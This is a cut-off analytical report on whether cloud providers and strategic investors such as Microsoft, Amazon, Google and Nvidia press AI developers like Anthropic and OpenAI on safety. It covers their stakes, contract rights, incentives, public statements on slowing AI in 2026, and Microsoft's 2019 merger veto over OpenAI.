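# Whether cloud providers and strategic investors press AI developers on safety or shield them

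## Who the partners are and what power they have over AI developers

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, depend on a few much larger companies for computing power, money and customers. The main ones are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip designer Nvidia. The first three are cloud providers. They rent out computing power in their data centres and resell developers' models to their business customers. All four are also strategic investors, meaning shareholders that also have a business tie to the developer. In this report, "partner" means a company in either role.

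An AI developer can hardly work without its partners, so they could act as a check on it. A partner could refuse to sell a model it thinks is dangerous. It could also defend the developer against regulators, ask it to drop a restriction that reduces sales, or keep quiet. A partner's power depends on what it owns, what it supplies and what the contracts allow.

AI developers depend on their partners first for compute, the computing power needed to train models and then run them for users. Both jobs take very large numbers of specialised chips, which a developer has to reserve before it knows what it will earn. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) examines the stock-market filing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later, these costs came to 55 percent of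 revenue, because revenue (by then $16.3 billion for the half-year) had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had already reserved. A developer needs outside funding while its costs exceed its revenue, and the companies that own the data centres have the cash to provide it.

The cloud provider buys shares in the developer, and the developer spends a large part of the proceeds on the provider's computing capacity. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer regulator, describes this pattern. One provider had written internally that the downside was limited because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

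One company can hold several roles at once. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude for a fee, own large blocks of Anthropic's shares and sell competing models. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it cannot easily predict or reduce the resulting conflicts.

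### What the partners own and what the developers owe

Microsoft's tie to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dates from 2019. Several key figures came out in May 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in all. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion. A footnote described an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

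OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. At the time, the two companies put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent. Later funding rounds will have diluted that share, but OpenAI has made no public filing that shows the current figure. Amazon, a newer backer, announced in February 2026 that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion immediately and the rest subject to conditions.

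OpenAI's spending promises are also hard to determine precisely. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) is only a rough guide, because it comes from a market-news site and counts contracts at face value. It lists OpenAI promises of $250 billion to Microsoft and about $300 billion to Oracle, another cloud provider. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

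Anthropic has had to disclose far more because it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg took the figures for Amazon and Google from the final prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum owed to Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) gives the sums that Microsoft and Nvidia committed in late 2025.

| Partner | Stake in Anthropic | Money invested or committed | Anthropic's minimum spending with the partner |
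|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | about $18bn | $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting | about $33bn, including $10bn at the listing | $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | not stated | $5bn, plus shares bought at the listing | $44.9bn, to May 2033 |
| Nvidia | not stated | $10bn, plus shares bought at the listing | none stated |

At the listing price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, Amazon's shares about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that can convert into shares. Converting them all would give it a 23.6 percent stake, but the notes can convert only while its stake stays at or below 12 percent. Amazon could have waived that limit for the listing but chose not to.

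Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. The only ways out Zinner found are a serious breach of contract that the supplier fails to put right and, in Microsoft's case, a failure to deliver part of the capacity. Others give larger totals. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. Adding up all the contracts does not give the amount Anthropic must pay, because only some are firm minimums. Others allow either side to cancel or depend on chips that suppliers have yet to deliver.

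### What the FTC found in the contracts

Share counts alone don't show who may decide what, but the FTC's staff had a rare view of the contracts. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over documents about their partnerships. The cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships, by the FTC's later count. The staff anonymised most of what they found, so readers learn that "at least one partnership" contains some right, but seldom which one. The staff drew no legal conclusions, and their evidence stops in September 2024, before Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms. Their study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of rights that partners obtain than to the rights they hold today.

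The staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Partners had used such rights to differing degrees, and the staff did not claim that the rights amounted to day-to-day control.

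One contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was also available on the partner's cloud. The partner's motive was commercial, since it did not want to sell second-best versions. But a clause like this also involves the partner in every launch, which gives it a chance to object.

Cloud providers had access to specifications of the developers' newest models, the methods for building them, and the processes for testing and deploying them. Under at least one agreement, the companies exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time at the other firm. One respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Providers also saw confidential financial information, and one received weekly revenue trends. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another regarded the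 partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete.

The staff were concerned about competition, because a provider might use what it learned to build rival products. The same access also matters for safety. A partner may know of a model's weaknesses well before any regulator does, and it can act on that knowledge or keep it to itself.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, concurred in part and dissented in part on the Commission's study. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, still held in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

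### The levers and how strong they are

Shareholders ordinarily press a company through votes and board seats, but Anthropic's big partners have almost no power to do this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by strategic partners and carry no vote except where the law requires one. The shares generally become voting stock when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

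The Long-Term Benefit Trust also protects the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic created it to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Together, the trust and the founders' votes prevent Amazon and Google from controlling Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles a good-governance body more than a safety body, and he reads the filing as letting the founders overrule it if the employees side with them.

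Contract vetoes are stronger but narrow. A partner with a veto can stop a decision only if the contract names that kind of decision, as Microsoft's did for certain OpenAI mergers. Outsiders rarely know which decisions these contracts cover. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its IPO filing, but large parts of the commercial agreements were blacked out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

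Cloud providers also write acceptable-use terms, which set out what customers may do with a service. These terms can be broad, and a provider can invoke them without anyone's permission. They are better suited to stopping a particular use or user than to changing how a developer trains its models. They give a provider real power over a small customer, but it would need a very strong reason to enforce them against a customer that has promised $110 billion.

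Control of compute is in theory the greatest power a cloud provider has over a developer, since a developer without computers has no product. But a provider that cut off a paying developer would lose the revenue, reduce the value of its own stake and probably face a lawsuit. Smaller steps seem more plausible, such as delivering capacity late or moving the developer down the queue. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Its contracts with SpaceX lack the usual lock-in. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic and also builds models that compete with Claude. The contracts could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, but after early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Zinner. SpaceX will then be able to withdraw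 a substantial part of Anthropic's compute without giving a reason.

Removal from a model catalogue is milder and more usable. The catalogues are online shops, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where business customers choose among models from several developers. A provider can remove one model without changing the rest of its relationship with the developer, and can restore the model once the developer fixes the fault. Anthropic gets 44 percent of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, so losing a large one would hurt. Customers who wanted the model badly enough could still buy it directly from Anthropic or through another cloud.

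A partner's power to withhold future funding matters most when a developer is short of money. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more to Anthropic, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. The published conditions reward growth, and none of those that Zinner and Rijo describe concerns safety. Anthropic also isn't short of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash and investments at $131 billion before its listing, which raised another $81.3 billion. For now, the power to withhold funding gives partners little influence over Anthropic, though it could give them a lot over a developer that spends more than it earns and has few other backers.

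Private advice is easy to give and leaves little trace, and its weight depends on who gives it. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, wrote that the largest investors' views would count for more than those of the roughly 270 others. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met both the US defence secretary and Anthropic's chief executive during that dispute, in early 2026. The six investors whom Mathews interviewed disagreed about what Anthropic should do, so shareholders' advice may conflict. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had objected to two possible OpenAI board members because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that the board could have ignored him.

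Public statements influence a developer by affecting its reputation with customers, employees and politicians. A partner that criticises a model in public is also criticising something it owns and sells, so such criticism is probably rare, and people probably take it seriously when it comes.

Unlike the other levers, reports to government require no contract or shares. They depend on the government's power to act. An official who can restrict a model's sale may listen closely to a company that hosts it and has tested it, as Amazon had when it warned the US government about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But the partner cannot control the response, and officials may do nothing or do more than the partner wanted.

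Developers weaken most of these levers by using several clouds. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. OpenAI was exclusive to Microsoft for years but can now offer its products on any cloud. Using several clouds protects a developer equally from partners that want looser limits and partners that want tighter ones, because another provider may host a model that one refuses. The protection is incomplete. FTC staff pointed out that software for one maker's chips may not run on another's, and that long contracts add to the cost of leaving. A developer also cannot quickly replace billions of dollars' worth of machines.

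The partners also depend on the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in compute contracts on AIStockWire's list, so the suppliers have built their plans around two customers. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" when it diverted scarce machines from its own researchers. A partner this dependent on a developer has good reason to hesitate before using its considerable influence.

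### The range of conduct

A partner can use its position in very different ways, even over a single model. It withholds information when it keeps safety-relevant facts from someone with a role in overseeing the model, such as a director, a regulator or a joint review body. Developers can also withhold information, including from their partners. A partner stays silent when it hides nothing from overseers but takes no side and keeps selling. It shields a developer when it actively protects the developer from regulators, courts, critics or the developer's own board, for instance by lobbying against a rule or supporting the developer in a lawsuit.

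Pressure is any act meant to change what the developer builds, releases or permits. A partner presses for looser limits when it asks the developer to launch earlier or lift a ban on a profitable use. It presses for tighter limits when it demands more tests before release, refuses to host a model, or insists on better safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks). A partner's reasons for wanting looser or tighter limits are partly financial.

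These kinds of conduct can overlap. A partner that supports a developer in court against a government's demand for looser limits is shielding the developer and also helping to keep a safety rule in place. Outsiders also can't distinguish a partner that urges caution only in private from one that says nothing, until a leak or a lawsuit reveals the messages.

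## Why a partner might press for caution, and why it might not

Much of what partners do stays private, so their incentives are often the best guide to their conduct. Because a partner answers to its own shareholders, it has reason to worry about a dangerous model if the model could hurt the partner itself. It also has reason to resist a restriction that would reduce its sales, its share value or the developer's goodwill.

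*Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys what nine kinds of actor can do to improve how AI companies behave. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), investors can raise concerns with management, vote on shareholder resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares in protest, or sue. Corporate partners can use their market power over the companies they deal with.

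Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, so they cannot pass resolutions or replace the board. Either could sell its stake, but selling so large a stake quickly would lower the price it received. Either could sue, but a lawsuit would damage a company it partly owns. They can still argue in private or use their power as suppliers and resellers, but a partner will do so only if it has a motive.

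### Reasons to press for caution

A cloud provider that resells a model ties its own reputation to it. Business customers buy partly on trust, and providers compete for it. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is betting that stronger safeguards and lower prices will win businesses over while Microsoft and Google catch up. Revell's *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026) reports Nadella saying that technology companies must earn "social permission" from the public. He was talking about jobs, but a serious accident would also make the public less willing to grant that permission.

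However, a partner can protect its brand without changing the developer's model. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argued in November 2026 that trust comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, reports that Garman wants an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to have no more permissions than the person operating it. AWS can sell such controls, so an unsafe model is partly a business opportunity. The controls should help when an agent might delete a customer's files, but they do much less when a user gets the model to give instructions for a cyberattack, because that harm happens outside the customer's systems.

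Legal liability has mixed effects on a partner's caution. A shareholder ordinarily cannot lose more than it invested, but an injured person could sue a company that hosts or resells a model for its own negligence. Large partners are attractive defendants because they can pay. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover has too little reason to take care. A developer with large debts and heavy losses fits that description better than Amazon or Microsoft does, although a catastrophe could exceed even their assets. A contract may also oblige the developer to reimburse the partner's legal losses, but that promise is worth little if the incident bankrupts the developer.

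Negligence depends partly on what the defendant knew. A provider that tests a model, finds a dangerous fault and keeps selling it will be in a worse position in court than one that never looked. Fear of liability can therefore discourage testing. But courts also consider what a company should have known, and a provider with the access that the FTC's staff described would struggle to plead ignorance. A partner that finds a fault also has a selfish reason to report it, since a documented warning would help its defence later.

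Partners need governments too, for contracts, permission to build data centres and tolerable regulation. Bensinger writes that US voters rejected aggressive data-centre building in November 2026. A disaster involving a hosted model would presumably harden that opposition. But how a partner wins a government's goodwill depends on who is in office. *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026) reported that President Trump called fears about AI safety a hoax in September. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees the AI doomsayers are* reports that Huang told the president "you saw through all of that". Nvidia needs the same government's permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries, so its dependence on the government's goodwill gave it no reason to call for caution that month.

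Unlike most shareholders, cloud providers also employ people who can test a model. Researchers' findings reportedly led to Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*). Skilled staff make it easier for a partner to find problems and harder for the developer to dismiss its complaints. But employing them doesn't give the partner a motive to press for caution, and it may prefer to have them work on its own models.

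The last argument for caution applies to partners with stakes in several developers. If an accident at one developer turned customers and governments against the whole industry, Amazon would lose on its investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and on the data centres it built to serve them. A fall of one third from Anthropic's listing price would alone cost Amazon about $54 billion. An investor in a single developer has less to lose if the industry's reputation suffers.

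Amazon's stakes in several AI developers make an industry-wide restriction more expensive for it. They also limit its losses from a smaller accident, because customers who leave one developer may move to another that Amazon also hosts and partly owns. Holding several stakes should therefore make a partner worry more about a disaster that discredits AI in general, and perhaps less about a failure confined to one company.

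### Reasons to hold back

Delay can reduce the value of a partner's shares. The share price of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, plunged on 14 September 2026 as calls to slow AI grew, according to Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026). SoftBank's funds have put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI, according to 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*. One day's fall is weak evidence, since many things move a share price, but it suggests that stock-market investors expected a slowdown to be costly for a company with so much money in one developer.

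Cloud revenue is fairly well protected against a late launch, which does not reduce Anthropic's minimum payments unless it leaves the company unable to pay. Other buyers would probably take any spare capacity. Jassy said on a podcast in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and a large part for 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026). A short delay to one model would hurt a cloud provider mainly through its shares and its resale fees, but a long slowdown across the industry could leave it with data centres that nobody needed.

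Partners also build products on the developers' models. Microsoft's Copilot assistants rely on OpenAI's models, so withdrawing them would interrupt services that Microsoft's customers have paid for. This dependence makes restrictions more expensive for Microsoft, but it also means that a dangerous fault in a model can appear in a product with Microsoft's name on it.

If models become interchangeable, a reseller should lose less when one goes off sale. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy told analysts in October that six to eight models might handle at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers would use several. If he is right, the loss will be small, but he has an interest in this forecast because Amazon resells many models.

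A partner may also fear that an offended developer will take its next large order to another cloud. In 虎嗅's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the same podcast, Jassy says the leading AI laboratories are willing to pay very high premiums for power and chips. He adds that Amazon would not squeeze out its long-standing customers to serve them. The shortage of capacity and the existing contracts both strengthen the partner's position. The fear is more reasonable for future orders, or where the partner relies on the developer for early access to models and technical information that no contract fully guarantees.

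### When the partner is also a rival

A partner that trains its own models may gain from a restriction on the developer's models, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Customers who cannot buy Claude may buy Google's Gemini. Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic only slightly reduces this incentive. If a restriction cost Anthropic $1 billion in value, Google would lose $134 million through its shares. Google would still benefit overall if its own models gained more than the $134 million plus whatever it lost in resale fees and computing orders.

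The direct gain is smaller for a partner whose models are well behind. Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, admitted in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap in a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) notes that Amazon's models do not usually count as direct competitors to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet such a partner has another reason to welcome a general slowdown, which would give it time to catch up.

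Some observers suspected that Microsoft was urging caution out of self-interest. When Nadella supported slower development in September, the Polish technology site Spider's Web asked in the headline of *Nawet Microsoft mówi dziś* (2026) whether the company was panicking because it was losing. Nadella had already warned in June that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*, 2026). Microsoft would profit if power moved from the companies that make models to those that host and manage many of them, but Nadella may still be right about the danger.

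A rival's warning can be true, so the evidence for the fault matters more than the motive. Outsiders can still look for signs of the motive in what the partner does next. If the partner is really concerned about safety, it should show the developer its evidence, accept the same test for its own models and drop the objection once the developer fixes the fault. A partner that mainly wants an advantage would prefer a vague accusation and a long suspension.

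### A rule for when a partner presses

These arguments fit into a simple rule. A partner presses for a restriction when

q × L > C + R

Here q is how much the restriction would reduce the chance of a serious incident. L is the partner's own loss if the incident happened, including damage to its brand, lawsuits, lost shares and hostile governments. C is what the restriction would cost the partner in delayed sales and interrupted products. R is the harm to the partner from straining its relationship with the developer.

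As an example with invented numbers, suppose extra tests before a launch would cut the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, so q = 0.01, and C + R is $0.6 billion. If the incident would cost the partner $50 billion, the tests would save it $0.5 billion on average, which is less than $0.6 billion, so the partner does not press for them. If the incident would cost it $100 billion, the tests would save it $1 billion on average, so the partner presses for them.

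Now suppose the incident would cost society $1 trillion in total. The tests are then worth $10 billion to society in both cases, so society should want them if their total cost is lower. The partner ignores most of this benefit because it would bear only 5 or 10 percent of the harm. With $50 billion at stake, it presses only for measures that cut the risk by more than 1.2 percentage points. If the total cost to society is also $0.6 billion, society benefits from any cut above 0.06 percentage points. A self-interested partner would not ask for the many useful precautions whose effect falls between those two figures.

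The rule also shows when a partner would press for looser limits. Removing a restriction saves the partner C but adds an expected loss of q × L, and asking for the change may still strain the relationship, at a cost of R. The partner therefore asks only when C > q × L + R. The next table keeps q at 0.01 and splits the invented $0.6 billion into $0.5 billion for C and $0.1 billion for R.

| Partner's own loss from an incident (L) | Expected loss avoided (q × L) | What the partner does |
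|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $0.2bn | Asks for looser limits |
| $50bn | $0.5bn | Stays silent |
| $100bn | $1.0bn | Asks for tighter limits |

A partner stays silent whenever the gap between q × L and C is no larger than R. The more it values the relationship, the more often it will do nothing, whichever side its other interests favor. If the partner also competes with the developer, its profit from the restriction, G, is added to the left side of the original rule, which becomes q × L + G > C + R. If G were $0.7 billion, the partner would press even when q was zero and the restriction protected nobody.

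The rule assumes that pressure works, but the developer may refuse, and the partner will have strained the relationship for nothing. If p is the chance that the developer agrees, the partner presses when p × (q × L − C) > R. In the table's last row, p would have to be greater than one in five. Both p and R depend on how the partner applies pressure.

The rule also leaves out other partners. If the developer can move a refused model to another cloud, q is close to zero however dangerous the model is. Partners can also each wait for another to complain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all benefit if one of them persuaded Anthropic to fix a serious fault, but only the one that complained would risk its relationship with the company.

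Perhaps the largest gap is that nobody knows q for a rare disaster. Executives who want to keep selling can settle on a low estimate without being dishonest, especially when the costs of a restriction come this quarter and the incident may never happen. They may also act from conviction or because their staff insist. The rule helps identify whether a partner's interests favor caution, but it cannot replace evidence of what the partner did.

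### What partners said about slowing down in 2026

Partners had an unusual occasion to take a public position after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, an essay in which he asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. 虎嗅's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026) gives his two main reasons: AI systems were helping to build stronger ones, and an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, suggested that capabilities had outrun safety. 李 reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

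Microsoft gave the clearest support of any partner. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, wrote on 13 September that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He backed "deliberate pacing". ANI's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026) reports that he also backed "embedded evaluators", independent testers who work closely with the developers. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* adds that he wanted businesses to control their own data and more than a few companies to take part in governing AI.

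Microsoft's AI division followed with a 37-page draft code of conduct, which says its models must let people interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not expand their own tasks. In October Nadella called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI and said that those who deploy it should not simply rely on model makers' assurances, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). According to 虎嗅, this is a business strategy as well as a safety position. Banks and hospitals want audit logs, limits on permissions and a way to stop an agent, and Microsoft hopes to provide these tools.

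At Google, the support came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He spoke as the head of a laboratory that would itself have to slow down, so his position is weak evidence of what Google, as a cloud provider and shareholder, would ask of Anthropic.

Amazon said nothing publicly for five days after Amodei's essay. On 17 September a spokesperson said that companies should release models when they are ready for safe use, which requires rigorous testing and strong safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) treated this as Amazon's entry into the debate, but 李 points out that Amazon did not join the call to slow down. On the October podcast, Jassy called cybersecurity a more urgent threat than AI destroying humanity.

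Garman came closer to opposing a slowdown in his November post. About six weeks after Nadella had asked for an emergency brake, Garman wrote that nobody relies on one as the main protection on the road. According to Bensinger, Garman warned that "hype" about safety could distract leaders from building better software. He apparently considered a halt to new models one such distraction, because other companies would keep releasing poorly tested ones. But he asked developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. He also urged businesses to be bold in deploying AI, according to *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026).

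The emphasis of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's remarks on AI development changed a great deal within weeks. Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang said in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. On 15 September he said that companies should assess and control the risks themselves. Three days later, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reported that he wanted development to go "as fast as we can", and he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He still held that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His August and September remarks are compatible if each developer is responsible for deciding whether to slow down.

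In Kyoto on 4 October, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" and asked countries to work together (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*). But in another interview that month, he said he did not favour slowing down because technical progress was itself the solution (华尔街见闻, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*). He compared AI to cars, which became safer as societies adopted rules about drinking, traffic lights and which side of the road to use, though this comparison supports rules for AI at least as well as it supports rapid development.

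These positions roughly match the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry, and SoftBank has invested an enormous sum in one developer, so both would lose heavily from a general slowdown. Microsoft can sell the controls that nervous customers want. But five companies in one debate are too few to show whether interest or belief explains their positions, and Huang's tone changed more between August and September than Nvidia's interests did.

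The debate was also a poor test of whether a partner will confront a developer. Nadella was agreeing with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so his support put little strain on either relationship. The other partners' reactions are more informative because, at least in public, they asked for less caution than the developers did. Nvidia and SoftBank opposed a slowdown that the heads of developers they had funded were requesting, and Amazon declined to endorse it.

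### Predictions

The arguments lead to five predictions that the episodes from 2019 to 2026 can test.

1. Silence will be the usual response to a safety problem. Partners will press for caution mainly when the problem reaches their own products, customers or legal position. A partner that pressed hard over a danger to outsiders alone would count against this.
2. Partners will try private messages and extra filters before they suspend a model, and they will hardly ever cut off compute. An early public suspension of an important developer's model would be a surprise.
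3. A partner that relies on one developer will work harder to keep that developer's staff and models available than to defend its safety procedures, even if this means opposing the developer's own board.
4. When a government demands looser limits, partners will defend the developer as far as their own sales and rights are at stake. Those that most need the government's goodwill will say the least.
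5. Partners with competing models will press for caution more often than partners without them. If safety is the reason, they should hold their own models to the same standard and share their evidence with the developer.

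## Microsoft's contract rights and OpenAI's promises about AGI

In April 2018, fifteen months before Microsoft bought its first stake, OpenAI published a charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

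An investor has reason to dislike such a promise, since OpenAI might stop competing just as its technology became most valuable. The promise was also loose, because OpenAI would judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to AGI, and the charter gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

### The merger veto of 2019

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in a new for-profit company under OpenAI's nonprofit. Dario Amodei, then a safety leader at OpenAI, kept more than 200 pages of notes, according to Tech Brew. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz used them in their April 2026 New Yorker account of the deal, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

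In their account, Amodei gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands, with the charter's promise at the top. Altman agreed to keep that promise. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

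The evidence for the confrontation is the account of a man who now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, but there is separate evidence for the veto. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, including an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 about "Major Decisions", such as mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed approval from a majority of outside investors, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so none of them could be made without its approval.

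Musk's side chose the exhibits, so they are a partial record, but Microsoft executive Michael Wetter also testified that the company had approval rights of this kind. The memo doesn't settle whether someone added the merger provision late or whether Altman knew about it. Large investors often ask for a say over mergers because a merger can change or destroy what they bought, so Microsoft may not have had the charter in mind.

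The courts never ruled on whether Microsoft's investments betrayed OpenAI's mission. In January 2026 the judge ruled that Musk could go to trial on his claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

### What OpenAI could still do without a merger

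Although people at OpenAI called the promise "merge and assist", the charter doesn't mention merging. A merger veto alone would not have prevented OpenAI from halting its own training runs, sharing its safety research or lending staff to the other project. Taken literally, Amodei's "eighty per cent" seems too high.

But the veto took away the most dependable way of keeping the promise, which was a merger. A merger would have put OpenAI's researchers, models and money under the safer project's control, and it would have been hard to reverse. If OpenAI only paused, it would still have investors who wanted it to start again. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to dissolve, so it could not close down and give away its assets on its own.

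Other terms may have limited assistance more directly. A federal judge listed several as undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. A joint training run on Google's computers, for example, might have broken the exclusive supply term. Announcing a new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "can now jointly develop some products with third parties", which suggests that earlier contracts restricted such work. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the terms made an exception for the charter.

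The need for money was probably a bigger obstacle than any of these clauses, because a company that must meet a sales target to pay for its next computers is unlikely to stop competing voluntarily. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire's account of her deposition, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see this figure before they invested up to $10 billion more. This is Murati's recollection of what Altman said Microsoft wanted.

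OpenAI repeated the promise in a later essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Farrow and Marantz suggest the promise arguably came due in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". OpenAI kept competing. According to Euronews (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever tried to act on the promise, or that Microsoft obstructed it or asked OpenAI to drop it.

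### The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights

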